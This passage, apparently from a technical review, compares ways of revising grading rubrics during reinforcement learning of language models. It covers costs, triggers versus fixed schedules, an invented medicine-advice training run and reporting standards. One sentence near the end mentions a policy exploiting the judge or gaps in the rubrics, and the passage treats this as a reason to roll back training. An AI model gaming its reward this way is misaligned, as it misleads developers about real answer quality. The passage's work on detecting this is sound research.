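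Wu and colleagues found that each AMARIS update took 676 seconds and used 2.7 million tokens, or about 1.1 billion tokens over 400 steps. Diagnosing individual answers took 63% of the time and 86% of the tokens, while editing the rubric took 31 seconds. Revising the rubric less often would therefore save little if a model still diagnosed every answer.

Running rubric updates in the background, instead of waiting for each one to finish, reduced training time from about 146 hours to 80 with little effect on quality. Waiting gave scores 0.1 or 0.2 points higher on five benchmarks and 0.2 and 0.4 points lower on the other two. With per-prompt rubrics, background updates added about 3% to training time, while waiting added 67%.

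The background version saves no computation, and it saves waiting time only if the steps are long enough. A run with static rubrics would have taken about 76 hours, or roughly 685 seconds per step, so each 676-second update just fitted into one step. If steps took 300 seconds and updates still took 676, training would have to wait, because AMARIS lets the rubric lag by at most one version. The run would then take more than twice as long as one with static rubrics. Revising every third step would remove the wait, and the interval between revisions made little difference to AMARIS's results.

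The 78% for EvoRubrics also needs correcting. Ding and colleagues compared 500 steps of each method, but EvoRubrics used four prompts per step and the static run used eight. EvoRubrics therefore took about 3.6 times as long per prompt.

For RACE, Chen and colleagues give 512 judge calls per policy update and 1,024 per rubric update. The totals follow directly:

- 500 policy and 200 rubric updates: 256,000 + 204,800 = 460,800 calls
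- 500 policy and 500 rubric updates: 256,000 + 512,000 = 768,000 calls

RACE thus needs 40% fewer judge calls than a schedule with equal phases. Most of the saving comes from training the rubric generator less. The trigger contributes little, since a fixed schedule of 25 policy steps and 12 rubric steps would need about 502,000 calls.

A method with slower training steps can still reach its best score sooner. HarnessRL took 6.7 hours per 100 steps on a cluster of 128 GPUs, compared with 4.3 for GRPO with static rubrics. It reached its best average on five outside benchmarks, 49.8, after 17.5 hours, while GRPO took 20.4 hours to reach its best, 43.9. Rubric revision explains only part of this lead, since a version that changed only the criteria reached 47.2. Testing the proposed changes accounted for half of the added time, and without those tests the score fell to 45.9. This drop is the best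 evidence so far that testing is worth the time, although the tests covered changes to the hints as well as to the rubrics.

### An invented run from start to finish

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer trains a 4-billion-parameter model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. Each step uses 32 of the 800 training questions and samples eight answers to each. A pass through the data takes 25 steps, so a run of 400 steps uses every question 16 times and needs 102,400 judge calls, one per answer.

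Each question has its own rubric of six criteria worth two points each. Pharmacists wrote two of the six, which cover dangers such as drug interactions, and these two never change. The developer also sets aside 600 other questions. Every 25 steps, a stronger judge scores answers to half of them against fixed rubrics. The other half stays unused until the end.

The rubrics don't change during the first 25 steps, so the developer gets a complete set of scores without extra grading. (RACE similarly takes its starting thresholds from its first 50 policy steps.) All eight answers earn full marks in 1,150 of the 4,800 combinations of question and criterion, and all eight have the same total reward in 96 of the 800 groups. The developer reads 40 of these tied groups. The answers differ in quality in 28 of them, so a better criterion could separate them. The other 12 groups contain nearly identical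 answers, and no criterion would help much.

The developer also has the judge score 50 groups twice. In 48 of them the mean reward changes by less than 0.03, so changes smaller than that may be noise.

Per-prompt rubrics suit this task because a question about blood thinners needs different criteria from one about antibiotics. For a model that writes letters, the developer might start with a shared rubric, since shared rubrics did better in some of the writing tests.

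The case for a trigger is that criteria with full marks throughout are spread unevenly across the questions. Of the 800 questions, 260 have no such criterion and 120 have at least three. A fixed schedule that revised all 800 rubrics at once would spend about a third of its effort on rubrics with nothing to replace.

A criterion becomes eligible for replacement when all eight answers earn full marks on three visits in a row. Requiring only one such visit would cause too many false alarms. Even with three, a policy that meets a criterion 90% of the time has about a 55% chance of three such visits in a row within 16 visits. The rule delays many mistaken replacements but doesn't prevent them, so the pharmacists' criteria are exempt.

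Each question's rubric must go at least four visits, or 100 steps, between revisions. In Tian and colleagues' test of a single revision, the benefit was still growing after 20 steps. But their rubric was shared, so it was used at every step, and the four-visit minimum here is therefore a judgement. Each revision may replace at most two criteria, which limits the drop in any reward to 4/12, or 0.33.

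One question comes from a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants to use ibuprofen for back pain. A criterion asks for a safer painkiller, and every answer has suggested paracetamol on three visits in a row. The proposed change then goes through these steps:

1. A model compares two of the answers and finds a real difference. Only one mentions that regular use of paracetamol can also strengthen the effect of warfarin.
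2. A strong model writes a criterion that gives two points for explaining this and advising a blood test, and one point for the explanation alone.
3. The judge scores the same eight answers, which earn 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The average on this criterion falls from 2 to 0.5, and the mean reward falls by 1.5/12, or 0.125.
4. The change passes the score test because the answers get different scores and the mean reward falls by between 0.03 and 0.28.
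5. Another model, which doesn't see the scores, checks that the criterion is medically correct and relevant to the question. A pharmacist reads a random sample of the accepted criteria.

The limits in step 4 follow HarnessRL. Wang and colleagues required a revision of a faulty criterion to lower the group's mean by 3.1 to 28.0 points out of 100. They based the lower limit on the variation between repeated gradings of the same answers, and the upper limit on the typical range of rewards within a group. Step 5 is meant to catch irrelevant criteria that pass the score test. Annotators who examined 200 of HarnessRL's accepted rubric changes judged that 17.5% did not address the diagnosed fault.

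The developer logs every proposal, including rejected ones, with the step, the question, the current and proposed wordings, the scores under each and the result of every check. The developer also saves the full text of each rubric version, which makes it possible to retrain the model later on the final rubrics alone. That test gave opposite results for AMARIS and *MetaRubric*. Every 50 steps, the judge scores current answers on 50 replaced criteria, and the developer restores any criterion on which two or more of the eight answers lose points.

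| Steps | Proposed revisions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 0 |
| 51–100 | 370 | 310 |
| 101–150 | 240 | 200 |
| 151–200 | 175 | 140 |
| 201–250 | 135 | 100 |
| 251–300 | 80 | 50 |
| 301–400 | 0 | 0 |

The model in step 1 makes 1,400 comparisons and finds no useful difference in 400 of them. The other 1,000 need three more calls each, so revision adds 4,400 calls, or 4.3%. Because the calls in steps 2 and 3 cover eight answers each, the number of answers that models process rises by about 18%. The periodic checks of replaced criteria add a little more.

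Revision stops at step 300, or earlier if fewer than 40 proposals pass in 50 steps. The last new criteria can then influence the policy over at least four visits, and the definition of the reward stays the same throughout the final 100 steps. AMARIS mostly kept its rubric stable late in training, and HarnessRL accepted 1,240 rubric changes in its first 100 steps but only 140 in its last 100. These results suggest that late revisions matter less, but neither study tested a cut-off.

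Under a separate rule, the developer stops training and returns to the best checkpoint if the outside score is more than three points below its best at two evaluations in a row. Such a drop may mean that the policy is exploiting the judge or a gap in the rubrics.

### Conditions that favour a clock or a trigger

| Condition | Favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Short run | Clock | Reasoning |
| Shared rubric | Clock | Experiment, but without a triggered version for comparison |
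| People must approve the criteria | Clock | Reasoning |
| Small budget | Clock | Measured costs, which also reflect the type of rubric |
| Uneven progress across prompts | Trigger | Reasoning from measured revision counts |
| Costly revisions | Trigger | Reasoning from call counts |
| Long run | Trigger | One experiment with confounds |

In a short run, a trigger may not have time to collect enough evidence, especially if it needs several visits to the same prompt.

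Tian and colleagues revised a shared rubric five times on a fixed schedule, which improved on a static rubric at very little cost, but they didn't test a trigger on that rubric. The cost was low mainly because all prompts shared one rubric. Revising thousands of per-prompt rubrics on a fixed schedule could easily cost more than using a trigger.

The need for people to approve revisions is a stronger argument for a fixed schedule. A reviewer of RARE's shared rubric would have to read six criteria at five known points in each run. The triggered version made more than 1,100 revisions per run, at unpredictable times.

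Uneven progress is a reason to use a trigger, because many rubrics need no change at a given moment. RARE revised on 31% of visits, and HarnessRL's accepted rubric changes amounted to about 2% of visits in its first 100 steps. These figures indicate how much work a trigger can avoid, but not whether it trains a better policy. The saving is larger when each revision takes a lot of work, provided that the check takes little.

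The evidence for adaptive revision in long runs is RACE's lead over fixed phases, which may come partly from training the rubric generator less. A long run gives an adaptive trigger more chances to respond to change. But if the need for revision simply declines over time, a fixed schedule with widening intervals would work too.

Some runs meet conditions from both groups, such as a long run in which experts must approve every criterion. The developer could then use the scores to identify which criteria need attention and save the proposed revisions for reviews on fixed dates. This combination is also untested.

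### What to report about such a run

Other researchers can judge the result only if the report gives them the following:

- The number of proposed and accepted revisions, and the steps at which they took effect. A total of 800 would hide the fact that 310 of them came between steps 51 and 100.
- The number of training runs with different random seeds, and how much their results varied. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as assumed earlier for RACE, three runs of each kind leave a standard error of about 0.6 on the difference. A lead of one point would then be inconclusive. Wang and colleagues used three seeds for every method, while Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the cost.
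- The budget of each method in steps, model calls, tokens and hours, with a comparison at equal cost. Wang and colleagues gave every method the 17.5 cluster hours that HarnessRL needed to reach its best outside score. GRPO reached 43.8 in that time.
- The prompts, criteria and judge of the fixed evaluation, and whether it helped to choose the checkpoint. If it did, the report should also give the score of the final checkpoint. For HarnessRL this was 49.4, slightly below its best of 49.8.
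- A static baseline with the same starting policy, initial rubrics, judge and training settings. A claim about timing also needs a run with the same number of revisions at times that don't depend on the scores.
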